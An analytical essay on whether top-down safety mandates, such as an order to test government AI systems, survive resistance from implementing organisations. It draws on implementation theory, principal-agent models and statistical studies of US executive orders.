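# Whether top-down safety mandates survive resistance from the organisations that must implement them

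## What counts as a top-down safety mandate, and as its survival

A top-down safety mandate is a binding instruction or public commitment, intended to prevent harm, that someone at the top of a hierarchy issues for others to carry out. A president who orders federal agencies to check their software for dangerous faults has issued one. So has a chief executive who publicly promises that the company will test every new product before selling it, since the work then falls to engineers who may never have seen a draft of the promise. *There Ought to Be a Law!*, the Department of Justice Canada's overview of policy instruments, lists mandates beside inducements, capacity building and changes to the system itself. The people who receive a mandate, unlike those offered a grant or a training course, are not free to decline it.

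Schneider and Ingram observe in *Behavioral Assumptions of Policy Tools* that public policy is almost always meant to get people to do things they would not otherwise have done, or to enable them to do so. People may still not do those things. A reviewer on the law site Jotwell notes that political appointees lack perfect control over the career staff beneath them, though this may go unnoticed while everyone wants the same thing. Cases in which staff would otherwise have chosen something else are therefore the better test of whether mandates survive.

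### The parties to a mandate

Suppose a chatbot has just given thousands of citizens wrong advice about their benefits. To prevent a repeat, a minister orders every government department to test any AI system before using it. The minister's office wrote the order in three weeks without consulting any of the departments.

The minister is the sponsor, the senior person whose authority and attention keep a mandate in force. Attention matters because orders are not carried out automatically. Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) take that point from the presidential scholar Richard Neustadt in *The Policy Implementation Process*, an early attempt at a general framework for studying how policy becomes practice, and add that an order needs some mechanism to force action. A minister who signs an order and never follows it up supplies little beyond authority. The departments are the implementing organisations,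 a term that covers any agency, company, unit or profession whose staff must do what the mandate says.

Ownership is the say that an implementing organisation had in designing a mandate and has in changing it. In the example, the tax department has almost none. Drawing on an earlier review of research on organisational change, Van Meter and Van Horn give several reasons to think ownership matters: people who helped to make a decision understand it better and feel more committed to it, and subordinates tend to resist any innovation that comes solely from their superiors. They also caution that taking part does not necessarily produce agreement. If the minister had consulted the tax department, it might only have objected sooner. Even agreement, they add, does not remove every problem of implementation.

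Capacity is the staff, skill, money and legal power needed to comply. The tax department in the example has sixty AI systems but only four people who know how to test one. It bought a dozen of the systems under contracts that forbid it to inspect the underlying model, so it also lacks the legal power for those.

An audit office that reports to parliament could also ask to see the departments' test results. It would be an outside enforcer, meaning a court, legislature, auditor or inspector that can check or compel compliance and answers to neither the sponsor nor the implementing organisation. The order may also go to a financial regulator whose head the minister cannot dismiss. Such a regulator is an insulated agency, meaning that its legal structure limits the control a president or minister has over it, so the order may be little more than a request.

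### What can become of the order

Two years later, the order has fared differently in each department. At transport, engineers test every system before launch, and last spring they held back a route-planning tool that failed. This is practical survival, meaning that the required behaviour still happens.

The order is also in force at the interior ministry, but officials have obtained exemptions for pilot projects, for systems bought before the order and for anything related to national security. The deadline for everything else has been postponed twice. This is dilution, in which a mandate stays in place while exemptions, delays or narrow readings reduce what it requires.

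The benefits department has a signed test certificate for every system, but staff fill in the certificates from a template on the morning of the launch and nobody runs a test. Paperwork that shows compliance while practice is unchanged is called symbolic compliance. It is a form of decoupling. The review *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* reports that researchers on organisations commonly understand decoupling as a gap between policy and practice.

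Then a new minister takes office and withdraws the order. That is reversal, the formal repeal, withdrawal or replacement of a mandate.

Formal survival means only that the text is still in force. Before the new minister arrived, the order was in force at transport, interior and benefits, so a researcher who checked the official register would have recorded three successes. The day after the withdrawal, the same researcher would have recorded three failures, even though the transport engineers had come to rely on their tests and kept running them. The register overstated the mandate's effect on practice before the withdrawal and understated it afterwards, so researchers have to measure practice separately to find out what became of a mandate.

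Scoring legal adoption and practice separately changes results in real data too. National governments must first write European Union directives into national law and then see that officials and courts apply them. In *Notified and Substantive Compliance with the EU Law in an Enlarged Europe*, Zhelyazkova, Kaya and Schrama (2016) used evaluation reports that outside experts had written at the European Commission's request. For each directive, they calculated what share of the relevant provisions a country had put into law correctly and what share it applied correctly. The newer member states of Central and Eastern Europe generally passed the laws faster than the western ones, but the quality of their laws and practice did not match that speed. In practical application they kept level with the older members, except in social policy, where they fell behind.

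The same project shows why so many researchers settle for the formal measure. From the reports, the team could judge legal conformity for 65 directives, but practice for only 24. Zhelyazkova and colleagues point out that most large statistical studies in the field rely on what governments report to the Commission, and governments may have reasons to exaggerate. The benefits department with its drawer of certificates is in the same position.

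A mandate can survive in practice without improving safety. Van Meter and Van Horn distinguish a policy's performance (whether the intended services are delivered) from its impact on the problem, and they note that officials can carry out an ill-conceived policy effectively with little benefit. The transport engineers may be diligently running a set of tests that misses the faults most likely to hurt someone.

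The standard to measure practice against is also hard to choose. The political scientist Jan-Erik Lane finds the term "non-implementation" unclear because it might mean a malfunctioning programme, a missed goal or an unintended outcome, so an observer may find failure too easily or not at all. Van Meter and Van Horn suggest that sponsors may leave objectives vague on purpose, to get a friendly response from the people who must act on them. Ramoglu, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, argue that policymakers often promote rituals, silently expecting organisations to recognise them as rituals. If the first minister mainly wanted a reassuring headline, the benefits department provided one. The workable standard is the behaviour that the text requires, whatever the sponsor privately hoped for. Where the text is too vague to require any particular behaviour,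 there is no good way to judge whether the mandate survived.

### Resistance, and what looks like it

Resistance is deliberate action or inaction by an implementing organisation that keeps a mandate from taking effect. In *Civil Servant Disobedience*, the legal scholar Jennifer Nou calls it a historically unexceptional feature of government administration, and finds that the Trump administration's years were new in how publicly civil servants defied their superiors. Her earlier essay, *Bureaucratic Resistance from Below*, catalogues tactics from working slowly and leaking documents to suing one's own agency and resigning. The forms that matter most for the minister's order are mostly less public than a lawsuit, and nearly all of them can look the same as the behaviour of a department that wants to comply but can't.

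The simplest form of resistance is delay. Officials at the interior ministry keep putting off the testing programme. Nou notes that a slowdown is harder to detect than a strike because employees still perform their duties. The tax department is also late, but because it has only four testers. Ten more testers would reduce its backlog but make no difference at the interior ministry.

Exemptions are harder to judge, because every sensible rule needs some. A department short of capacity will ask to exempt the systems that are hardest to test, such as those its contracts bar it from inspecting. If officials ask to exempt the systems they most want to deploy, including some they could test quickly, lack of capacity is a weak explanation for the request.

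In a narrow reading, the department's lawyers conclude that "AI system" means only chatbots, or that a system is not in "use" during its first year. Confusion can produce the same result. Staff cannot carry out standards they do not understand, and people distort messages, sometimes unintentionally, as they pass them down a hierarchy or across to another organisation. A clarifying letter from the minister is a fair way to tell the two apart, because confused staff will change what they do, while lawyers who want to avoid the work will find another reading.

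Falsified records are always deliberate, although a shortage may supply the motive. A unit with no testers and a fixed launch date is under some temptation to sign anyway. Without deceit, a lack of capacity leads to gaps and late entries. Careless mistakes make a department look better than it is in some cases and worse in others. If every error makes the department look better, an auditor should start asking to see the tests.

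Lobbying the sponsor is visible to the sponsor, as when the head of the health department tells the minister that testing will delay cancer screening. Departments that lack the capacity to comply also lobby, usually for money, staff or time. A department that turns down all three and keeps asking for repeal is objecting to something other than its lack of capacity.

Finally, officials can wait for the sponsor to leave. Career civil servants in the United States have legal protection in their jobs, and political appointees cannot dismiss them without a difficult fight, so the bureaucracy, in Nou's phrase, "takes the long view". If an election is eighteen months away, a department need only avoid steps that are hard to undo, such as hiring testers or signing a contract for a test facility. An overstretched department tends to make slow and patchy progress, whereas one that is waiting makes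 almost no progress and its timetable resembles the electoral calendar.

Most failures to carry out a mandate look the same to a minister, who sees only that too few items in a progress report have been ticked off. Van Meter and Van Horn write that superiors frequently have little idea what their subordinates are doing, and cite research showing that reporting systems are often inadequate and that superiors often do not want to know. The public is no better informed. *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, by Heo and Wirsching, formally models voters who cannot tell whether poor service after a reform is caused by the reform or by staff resisting it.

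None of the tests above is decisive, partly because capacity is to some extent a choice. A department that dislikes the order can decline to budget for testers and then report, truthfully, that it has none. An order can also fail without either resistance or a lack of capacity. Williams (2020), in *Beyond state capacity*, describes capacity as a hypothetical potential that usually differs from what bureaucracies do, because they have internal problems of information and incentives and answer to several political masters. A department may have enough testers and no objection to the order, and still launch untested systems because its purchasing office never tells the testers what it has bought. Such failures are common enough that non-compliance should not be assumed to be sabotage. In the research on European law that Zhelyazkova and colleagues survey, most findings trace non-compliance to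 low administrative capacity or poor coordination inside ministries.

Resistance can also be well founded. Suppose the ambulance service has a new dispatch system that makes fewer mistakes than the old one. Six months of compulsory testing would keep the worse system in use for longer, which the dispatchers know and the minister's office does not. Or the required test may need real patient files, which the health department cannot give to outside testers without exposing them. *Working to rule, or working safely?*, a review of research since 1986 on workplace safety rules, contrasts two views of rules. In one, rules are fixed limits that managers impose on operators, and violations are bad behaviour to suppress. In the other, operators are experts, and much of their competence lies in adapting rules to circumstances. A dispatcher who goes around the testing order may therefore be a good dispatcher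 on the second view, despite being an offender on the first.

Staff who merely dislike the extra work can make the same claim, so an outsider needs evidence about the alleged harm itself. One tactic in Nou's catalogue, building a record, provides some. Staff assemble so much evidence that a decision-maker finds it hard to proceed in good faith, and others can check that evidence. Staff who quietly delay leave no such record, even when they are right.

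### Where the question arises in AI, and what evidence there is

AI safety mandates can run from a president to the agencies that use AI systems, from a government to the companies that build them, or from a chief executive to the company's research teams. Van Meter and Van Horn point out that superiors within a single organisation control hiring, promotion, dismissal and budgets. Between organisations, many of these powers are missing, and the higher authority has to rely on advice, persuasion, money and penalties. On paper, the chief executive is therefore best equipped to enforce a mandate, and a government facing a private company is worst equipped. A president falls between them because of protected staff and insulated agencies. But a chief executive can usually drop a commitment as easily as make one, and there may be no outside enforcer to object.

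There are several kinds of evidence on whether mandates survive, but few concern AI. Theoretical work starts from assumptions about what sponsors and staff want and derives which conditions should matter, but it cannot show how often those conditions hold. Statistical studies of presidential orders cover many cases at once, though archives record repeals far more reliably than daily practice. In randomised trials, researchers decide by lot which police units or clinics receive a reform, so they can attribute later differences to the reform, but the leaders who agree to take part may be unusually receptive to it. Before-and-after studies follow hospitals or police forces through the introduction of a compulsory programme and have trouble separating its effects from those of other changes in the same years. Case histories, such as those of weapons programmes or spaceflight, can show who resisted,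 how, and who noticed, but authors tend to choose cases that ended memorably, so the histories give no rate of success or failure. The record of AI safety rules in governments and companies bears most directly on the question, but it covers only a few years and much of it is self-reported by the implementing organisations.

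## Theories of why orders are carried out, diluted or reversed

An order can fail even when nobody opposes it. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky argued this in *Implementation* (1973), a study of a federal jobs project in Oakland, California. The agency in charge, the Economic Development Administration, planned to fund a hangar and a terminal and lease the terminal to a company, which would expand and hire minority workers. The project looked promising because the agency had its money, local actors seemed well disposed, and there was hardly any conflict (O'Toole, *The EDA in Oakland*, 2011). Several years later, almost nothing had happened on the ground. Pressman and Wildavsky concluded that the causes "were of a prosaic and everyday character". Officials had to get approvals from many participants and then hold them to what they had agreed.

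O'Toole notes that the two men fitted their theory to the story afterwards, and he doubts their claim that nobody had studied the subject before. The theory still became the usual starting point, largely because it comes with a simple calculation.

### The arithmetic of approvals

If an order needs *n* independent approvals, each with probability *p*, the chance of getting them all is *p*ⁿ. With thirty approvals at 95 per cent each, that chance is 0.95³⁰, or about 0.21, so the order fails about four times in five even though each approver is very likely to agree. With only fourteen approvals, the order is still more likely to fail than succeed. For a 90 per cent chance of getting all thirty, each approver would need to agree more than 99.6 per cent of the time.

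Bowen (1982) accepted the use of probability theory but disputed the assumptions that approvals are independent and that each can be sought only once. Approvals are rarely independent, since an official who sees that five colleagues have signed is more likely to sign, and a sponsor who is refused can ask again. Bowen drew four tactics from this (persistence, packaging approvals together, starting a bandwagon and scaling back the policy) and became much more optimistic about implementation. The figures below illustrate how much each tactic can matter and do not come from the article.

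| What the sponsor does | Assumption | Chance of full approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks each approver once | 30 independent approvals at 95% | 21% |
| Persists | One fresh request after any refusal, also at 95% | 93% |
| Packages approvals | Six joint meetings at 95% replace 30 separate requests | 74% |
| Starts a bandwagon | The first 5 approvals at 95%, the other 25 at 99% | 60% |
| Reduces the policy | Drops the parts that need 20 of the approvals | 60% |

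Persistence does best in the table, but only because the second request is assumed to have the same good chance as the first. That is reasonable if the tax department mislaid the form. If the interior ministry refused on purpose, it will probably refuse again, so persistence helps with mishaps but works poorly against resistance. Reducing the policy is a form of dilution, because the sponsor accepts a smaller order in return for better odds of approval. A researcher who counts only approvals would record this as an improvement.

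Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, re-examined the original model and found no empirical basis for its probabilities. Its result depends on the assumptions and computations, and the model fits only one special case of how implementation happens. He also suggests that success may require organisations to depend on one another, whereas the formula assumes independence. Hupe (2011), in *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, finds that policymakers still commonly believe that more links between intention and result make the intended result less likely, although researchers have hardly investigated the claim since Bowen's critique. The 21 per cent figure therefore doesn't estimate how often real orders succeed, but it does show that a low success rate is weak evidence of sabotage.

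The need for many approvals can also protect a rule once it is in place. Patashnik and Zelizer observe in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that American statutes are very hard to change once passed, though they argue that this doesn't guarantee their survival. A minister's order or a chief executive's promise lacks even that protection, because one person may be able to revoke it even if it needed thirty approvals to take effect.

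### Staff who bet on the sponsor's departure

Pressman and Wildavsky describe approvers who are mostly willing, whereas principal-agent theory starts from people who may not be. A principal (here the sponsor) hands work to an agent (the staff) who knows more about it and may want something else. Political scientists have disagreed about which of the two prevails. Heo and Wirsching contrast William Niskanen, who argued that bureaucrats use their private information to make politicians take-it-or-leave-it offers, with theorists of legislative control, who thought he greatly overstated bureaucrats' power and studied how politicians control them.

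A simple inequality, offered purely as an illustration, shows what the sponsor is up against. Staff comply if

*s* × *q* × *F* ≥ *k*

where *s* is the chance that the sponsor is still in post when it matters, *q* the chance that someone checks, *F* the penalty for being caught and *k* the cost of complying. The left side is the penalty that staff should expect if they ignore the order. Let *q* be 0.2, *F* be 100 and *k* be 10. If the sponsor is certain to stay, *s* is 1, the expected penalty is 20, and staff comply. If staff give the sponsor a 40 per cent chance of staying, the expected penalty falls to 8, and waiting is cheaper. The order, the inspectors, the penalty and the work are all as they were. The tipping point is at *s* = 0.5, and since *s* is what the staff believe, a rumour of a reshuffle can be enough to reach it.

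A sponsor with a 40 per cent chance of staying can win compliance back by doubling inspections, which raises the expected penalty to 16. An outside auditor who will still be there after the election, and who can impose the same penalty, removes the sponsor's chance of staying, *s*, from the inequality. The expected penalty then returns to 20 with no extra inspections. Ownership lowers the cost of complying, *k*. Staff who helped to design the test and think it useful may put its cost at 4, and they will comply even under a sponsor they expect to lose. Lack of capacity can make *k* too high for staff to meet, in which case a bigger penalty only punishes them for something they cannot do.

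The inequality leaves out motives other than avoiding costs and penalties. Most officials do not weigh the penalties before they follow an instruction, and some would carry out an order they disliked because they think that is the job. The inequality also allows staff only two options, paying 10 to comply or risking the penalty. Suppose the inspector looks at certificates and never at tests, and a certificate costs 1 to produce. Staff can then produce the certificate without testing, which avoids both the cost of 10 and the penalty.

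### When staff can affect who governs

In Heo and Wirsching's model, staff can change the sponsor's chance of staying, rather than only guess at it as in the discussion so far. An elected politician privately learns whether a reform works, then publicly introduces it or leaves things alone. The staff also know whether it works, and only they know how much they dislike it. If she introduces it, they secretly decide whether to undermine it. Undermining has drawbacks for them, such as the risk of punishment or the discomfort of serving the public badly. Voters see which policy she chose and how good the service is, but not whether the reform works or whether the staff undermined it. They then choose between her and an opponent who will repeal the reform if elected.

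Service quality depends on the reform, the staff's effort and luck. Voters cannot tell these apart, and the staff can exploit that. The staff resist when their dislike of the reform, multiplied by how much resistance would reduce the politician's chances of re-election, is at least as great as what they would lose by resisting.

That fall is largest when voters are undecided. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and sabotage lowers the average quality of service by one point. If voters re-elect the politician whenever quality is above the midpoint between the working reform and the sabotaged one, sabotage cuts her chances from about 69 per cent to 31. If voters love the reform and will forgive almost anything, her chances might drop only from 99.9 per cent to 97.7. If they distrust it so much that only superb service would win them over, she would almost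 certainly lose anyway, and sabotage again lowers her chances by only about two percentage points. In either of those cases, staff will not bother with sabotage if it has any real downside for them.

In the basic version of the model, staff undermine only reforms that would have done some good, because there is nothing to spoil in a reform that does not work.

The politician anticipates this resistance when she decides whether to introduce a reform. Heo and Wirsching find that when staff may resist, voters learn less from service quality and rely more on what they already believed. Supporters excuse bad results because the staff may have caused them. Sceptics become harder to persuade with good results, because if the staff were probably sabotaging the reform, they put its success down to luck. An unpopular reform therefore becomes riskier to introduce even if it works, while a popular one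 that does not work becomes more tempting because the politician can blame the staff. Both distortions occur together when a reform is moderately popular and resistance is easy.

The article illustrates each with American cases. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, many state legislators tried to end qualified immunity, which shields police officers from civil-rights lawsuits. Police unions warned that officers would hesitate to pursue criminals and that crime would surge, and by October 2021 at least 35 bills had died or been withdrawn. In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis restricted classroom materials, and when schools began pulling dictionaries from their shelves, he accused school officials of deliberately obstructing the policy. Neither case tests the model, because legislators might have dropped the immunity bills over rising crime, and the Florida officials may have been cautious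 about an unclear law.

The model is about street-level services such as policing, schools and the post, where the public sees the quality of the work directly. People notice when an ambulance is late, but they don't know when someone has skipped a software test. Officials who ignore the testing order might even make services look better for a while, because new systems arrive sooner. A company's staff also have no election to influence, though they may be able to influence a board. One part of the argument does seem to carry over. In the model, resistance works only because it is hidden. If voters could see it, they would discount the poor service and the staff would gain nothing.

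### Orders from above and judgement from below

Researchers on implementation disagreed early over whether to start their analysis from the order itself. Those in the top-down school do, and ask what its drafters should have done to get it carried out. Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian gave the best-known answer around 1980. They argued that an order needs clear and consistent aims, a sound theory of how the required actions will produce the result, and a legal structure that gives the implementing officials money, authority and reasons to comply. It also needs committed and skilful officials, continued political support, and conditions that do not change enough to undermine it.

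Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic statement of the bottom-up view. Teachers, police officers and social workers have too little time for their cases and rules that do not fit all of them, so they develop routines to cope. Lipsky argued that those routines are the policy, because they are all the public encounters. An article from Oriel College, Oxford, gives an example from Hupe, who calls total control by government "a fiction". A police officer stops a speeding driver, learns of a medical emergency and decides not to write a ticket. Few people would want the officer to apply the law in that case, even though it is unambiguous.

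The top-down school's case is strongest where harm is rare but serious. If one launch in 500 has a dangerous fault, a department that launches ten systems a year has about an 82 per cent chance of going ten years without meeting one. Its staff will then conclude, in good faith but wrongly, that the test has nothing to find. Only someone who sees the records of many departments can recognise the mistake, and that person is likely to be near the top. There is also a democratic argument for leaving the decision to ministers, because voters can dismiss them and have no such control over testers.

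Bottom-up researchers have a stronger case where conditions vary and mistakes show quickly, as they do to the ambulance dispatchers. When central rules apply to hundreds of different workplaces, only some local adaptation can achieve their purpose. Pressman and Wildavsky's own book moved somewhat toward this view, and the edition listed by University of California Press has chapters on implementation as evolution and as mutual adaptation.

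Both schools have weaknesses. If success requires committed officials, the top-down list offers little help to a sponsor whose officials would never have chosen the order, and who must therefore rely almost entirely on the legal structure. The top-down record can also look better than it is, because Van Meter and Van Horn hold that implementation begins only after a decision has set the goals and the funds are committed. By that definition, an order that never received any money would not count as a failed implementation. Bottom-up researchers have trouble saying when adaptation becomes evasion, since an officer with the discretion to let off a driver on the way to hospital can also use it to let off a relative.

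### Why paperwork and practice separate

In the compliance inequality, a worthless certificate is an easy way to cheat. John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered a more charitable explanation in a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony". Organisations adopt many of their offices, procedures and job titles because outsiders regard them as signs of a proper organisation, and outsiders' approval brings money and legitimacy. But outsiders' demands often conflict with one another and with the work. An organisation that tried to meet them all in practice might do its work badly, so it meets them on paper and lets staff get on with the job.

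The benefits department could easily end up relying on unchecked certificates even if all its managers are honest. The ministry wants a certificate for every system, and the treasury wants claims paid within ten days. A supervisor accepts the certificates because a qualified colleague signed them, and the minister accepts them because the supervisor did. Everyone trusts the next person in good faith, and nobody checks closely, partly because doing so would force someone to choose between the tests and the ten-day target. Outright falsification is an extreme form of the same problem.

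Meyer and Rowan argue that the problem starts with conflicting demands, so a tougher penalty for missing certificates would produce more certificates without ensuring more tests. Sponsors who want tests would have to resolve the conflict, for instance by relaxing the payment deadline, or send someone to watch the tests.

A related pattern may be very common. *Successful Failure in Public Policy Work*, a working paper, uses a large sample of policies to dispute the usual view that policies often simply fail. It finds that the most frequent result is a policy that delivers enough short-term products to promise success but never contributes to lasting change in the problem, and it treats this as worse than outright failure. The pattern is broader than Meyer and Rowan's, since the products can be real (a completed training course, a new testing unit) and still change nothing that matters. This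 is a reason to distrust any progress report that counts products.

### What holds a mandate in place after the sponsor has gone

A mandate that staff carry out faithfully can still lose its political backing. Patashnik and Zelizer describe a commitment problem: today's officeholders may change their minds, and even if they don't, people with other preferences will eventually replace them.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast proposed that the winners of a political fight can protect their victory by writing procedures that bind the agency long after they have gone, which other scholars call deck stacking. Applied to the testing order, this might mean a law that requires departments to publish their results, lets patient groups challenge a launch in court, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to skip a test. The order could then keep working under a later minister who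 did not care about testing, because patient groups would still care about it.

Patashnik and Zelizer think this overstates what winners can do. Losers usually help write the law too, and they add procedures of their own. Coalitions also change. Groups that fought for a rule may lose interest, and later decisions can cancel what the designers intended. Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle made a related criticism in 1989. They argued that a bargain can be undermined by the agency that carries it out or by the next coalition, and that protecting against one danger tends to increase the other. If the minister gives testing to an insulated agency, a hostile successor will find it hard to stop the tests, but the agency's head can also ignore the minister who created the agency.

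Some statistical evidence supports the importance of coalitions, though it concerns statutes and spending programmes. Patashnik and Zelizer cite work by Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, who found that American laws passed under unified government were more likely to last in their original form, and that laws passed against heavy opposition were more likely to be amended. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell put a spending programme's risk of being ended at one per cent a year during its first decade, which means about 90 per cent last ten years. The risk rises when the parties' strength in Congress differs from what it was when the programme began. These studies measure formal survival, and a law can stay on the books while its content is gradually lost.

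The Tax Reform Act of 1986 set out to simplify the tax code by removing special exemptions. The same party kept the White House in 1988, when Vice-President George H. W. Bush was elected president. Despite this continuity, Bush pushed for new corporate loopholes. Congress had not changed its procedures for passing tax bills, and lobbyists began using them again. By contrast, when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it set an expiry date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected them from competition. Companies that wanted the old system back then had no agency to run it.

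Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is about this difference. A reform lasts if it changes the politics around it, by weakening the institutions its opponents rely on and giving other people a reason to defend it. Scholars call the general process policy feedback. A reform's defenders need not be idealists or the people it was meant to help. In the testing example, they might be engineers whose careers depend on testing, firms that sell test equipment, and departments that have already paid for the engineers and equipment and would object if a rival avoided the expense.

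Patashnik and Zelizer describe several ways the process can fail. Sponsors can spread benefits so thinly that no one cares. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s began as a plan to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities, but by the time Congress passed it, 227 congressional districts were eligible for the same total funding. No group cared enough to defend it, and the government folded it into another programme within a few years. Benefits can also come too late. Social Security began collecting payroll tax in 1937 but was not due to pay pensions until 1942, and by the end of the 1930s it was losing popularity to a rival scheme that paid at once. Congress rescued it in 1939 by moving the first payments forward to 1940 and making them more generous.

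Safety mandates are likely to meet opposition because their costs fall immediately on organisations that know what they are paying, while the people spared an accident never find out. *The Quest for Durability*, the opening chapter of a book on European climate policy, argues that regulations with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits are generally more likely to build opposition than support. The chapter lists climate policies that governments cut back in Canada, Australia, the United States, Spain and Germany. It also warns that much of the research starts from policies that lasted, so it explains little about those that disappeared. Patashnik and Zelizer, however, name the Clean Air Act as a diffuse-benefit law that became self-reinforcing. They argue that such laws tend to last when they shift institutions in favour of common interests or create service providers with an interest in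 keeping them.

A mandate adopted after a disaster also becomes more vulnerable as memory of the disaster fades. Patashnik and Zelizer expected Dodd-Frank's origins in the 2008 financial crash to help opponents argue later that the financial law was no longer needed. A safety rule's success makes this problem worse, because the longer nothing goes wrong, the more the rule looks like a precaution against a danger that has passed.

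*The Quest for Durability* describes how a policy can become so fixed that its designers cannot adapt it to changes around it. The result is drift, in which the policy achieves less and less even though its text stays the same and people may obey it to the letter. A welfare payment drifts if it does not rise with inflation. A testing order would drift if it listed the faults of one generation of software and departments went on testing for those faults after buying systems that failed in other ways. Making rules easy to update avoids drift but also makes them easy to weaken.

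### Where the predictions differ

Some of these theories are compatible, and several of the problems they describe could affect the same order. But the theories make different predictions about events that researchers can observe.

Suppose the minister announces in January that she will leave in July. If staff weigh up penalties, compliance should start to fall in January, when their estimate of *s* falls. If the order was held up by the number of approvals it needed, the announcement should make no difference. On Lipsky's account, staff would carry on with routines that never depended much on the minister. On Patashnik's account, the important time is after she leaves, when it becomes clear whether anyone else wants the tests to continue.

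If the audit office doubles its inspections, principal-agent theory predicts more testing, while Meyer and Rowan's argument predicts more certificates but no more testing unless the inspectors watch it being done.

The theories disagree about the effect of consulting staff before issuing an order. Consultation adds participants, and by Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic each extra approval lowers the odds that an order is carried out. A bottom-up researcher would expect consultation to produce a rule that fits the work better and so meets less resistance. Patashnik and Zelizer's account of how losers shape laws suggests that departments would use the consultation to write in exemptions they would otherwise have had to fight for later. A study that recorded only whether staff complied would miss this, because staff can easily comply with a rule that requires very little.

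The theories also differ on which orders staff resist. In Heo and Wirsching's basic model, staff undermine effective orders, while on the bottom-up view they mostly work around orders that don't suit their unit. Compliance figures can't show which theory is right, because they would look the same under both. A researcher would have to check whether harm decreased in the units that complied, and even then, those might be the units the rule happened to suit. Assigning the rule to units at random would remove that doubt, but sponsors rarely agree to it.

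## Statistical studies of presidential orders

An executive order is a written directive from the president of the United States that tells federal agencies how to carry out the law. It has legal force but cannot contradict a statute, and any later president can revoke it. Presidents have issued thousands of these orders, though not at random, and political scientists have compared them to study whether agencies carry them out and whether later presidents revoke them.

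### Whether agencies respond

In *"Do This! Do That!" and Nothing Will Happen* (2015), the political scientist Joshua Kennedy studied how ten federal agencies responded to executive orders between 1989 and 2011. He used public records to measure compliance, counting an agency as having responded if it published a final rule (a finished, binding regulation) that cited the order as part of its legal authority. By that measure, the baseline chance of a response to any one order was slightly under 2.5 per cent.

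The other 97.5 per cent did not necessarily fail. Many orders need no rule, as Kennedy points out, because they do things like setting up a temporary advisory committee. Presidents also issue some orders partly to show that they are acting on an issue, according to Good Authority's *Good to know: executive orders and their cousins*. An order can also change a great deal without a rule. Kennedy's example of a powerful order is the one Harry Truman used to desegregate the armed forces, but a dataset like Kennedy's would have counted it as a success only if a military department had published a regulation that cited it.

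Responses were much more common when the president asked for something specific. If the order named the agency, the chance of a response rose to about 8.5 per cent. If it requested a formal rule, the chance was around 35 per cent, and if it did both, over 67 per cent. The last figure is the closest the study comes to a success rate, because a president who names an agency and asks for a rule presumably wants that agency to produce one. Nearly a third of such orders would still get no response. Kennedy's measure does not show whether the agencies that failed to respond were resisting, short of lawyers, or doing what the president wanted without citing the order.

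The 67 per cent is also a prediction from a statistical model. Naming the agency multiplies the odds of a response by about 3.6, and requesting a rule multiplies them by about 21. Applying both effects to the baseline gives nearly the same figure, 66 per cent. The actual rate among orders that did both could be somewhat different.

A final rule doesn't show whether practice changed. Andrew Rudalevige, a leading scholar of executive orders, ends his 2021 book *By Executive Order* by admitting that "we don't know" what happens after a president issues an order, according to a reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

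Kennedy also tested whether some kinds of agency respond more than others. Agencies with many sub-units were no less responsive than simpler ones. An agency's general political leaning made no noticeable difference either, so conservative agencies seemed as responsive to liberal presidents as to conservative ones. However, the further an agency's head was from the president ideologically, the less likely the agency was to respond.

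This is evidence against the idea that career staff routinely block orders they dislike on political grounds, but it isn't very strong. Managers can see and supervise the writing of a rule, and staff who wanted to resist would have better opportunities later, when applying it. The data also end in 2011. The Cato reviewer describes "open resistance" from civil servants under President Trump, including employees who lobbied against his nominees to lead their agencies, and worries that it may become normal under Republican presidents.

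Presidents who appoint more of their own people to gain control of an agency may reduce their control. Kennedy found that agencies with a higher share of political appointees responded to fewer orders. He suggests that loyal appointees may be less competent managers, but calls this purely speculative because he did not measure competence. Alternatively, presidents may send the most appointees to agencies where they already expect trouble, in which case the appointees would be a sign of the problem and might even be reducing it.

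Presidents and their appointees have other ways to pressure career staff. Kennedy (2017) interviewed former Interior Department officials for *The Limits of Presidential Influence*, a set of case histories. Two of them said that senior career managers do much of the work of carrying out orders and have weaker job protection than other civil servants. These managers are hard to dismiss, but their superiors can move them, and one particularly obstinate manager ended up in a much less desirable location.

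### Orders drafted with and without the agencies

Agencies have often written the orders they receive. Rudalevige examined a random sample of 544 of the nearly 5,850 executive orders issued from 1937 to 2004, according to a review on Notice & Comment, a blog about administrative law. He found that agencies outside the president's own office had written some 44 to 49 per cent of orders almost entirely. The legal scholar Adam White goes further in Notice & Comment's *By Quasi-Legislative Order*, writing that most orders are the agencies' own priorities, returned to them with the president's signature.

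When an agency drafts an order, gets the president to sign it and then carries it out, its compliance is very weak evidence of whether agencies obey orders they would not have chosen. An average compliance rate across all executive orders mixes these cases with orders that were imposed on agencies. To learn whether agencies comply more with orders they helped to write, researchers have to compare those orders with ones the agencies had no part in writing.

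Kennedy and Rudalevige (2025), in *Implementing executive orders in the administrative state*, compared agencies' responses to 103 orders issued between 1988 and 2004. As in Kennedy's earlier study, they counted a final rule as a response. They recorded how much the agency had helped draft each order and how far the law insulated the agency from presidential control. Excluding an agency from the drafting had little effect by itself. But when orders were written without the agencies, the more insulated agencies responded less.

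This is the most direct statistical test of ownership in the literature on presidential orders, and the result makes sense. An agency head who can lose her job may well carry out an order even if nobody consulted her about it. The head of an insulated agency is freer to judge the order on its merits, and is more likely to judge it a bad one if nobody consulted the agency. The compliance inequality implies the same pattern, since the burden of complying matters most where the penalty for refusing is small.

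The study's sample of 103 orders is small for detecting an effect that depends on two conditions at once. Presidents' reasons for leaving agencies out could also bias the results. They may exclude an agency because they expect it to object, which would make exclusion look more harmful than it is. Or they may keep the drafting in the White House for the orders they care about most and then press hard for results, which would hide some of the harm. The small average effect of exclusion might therefore be the sum of two larger, opposing effects.

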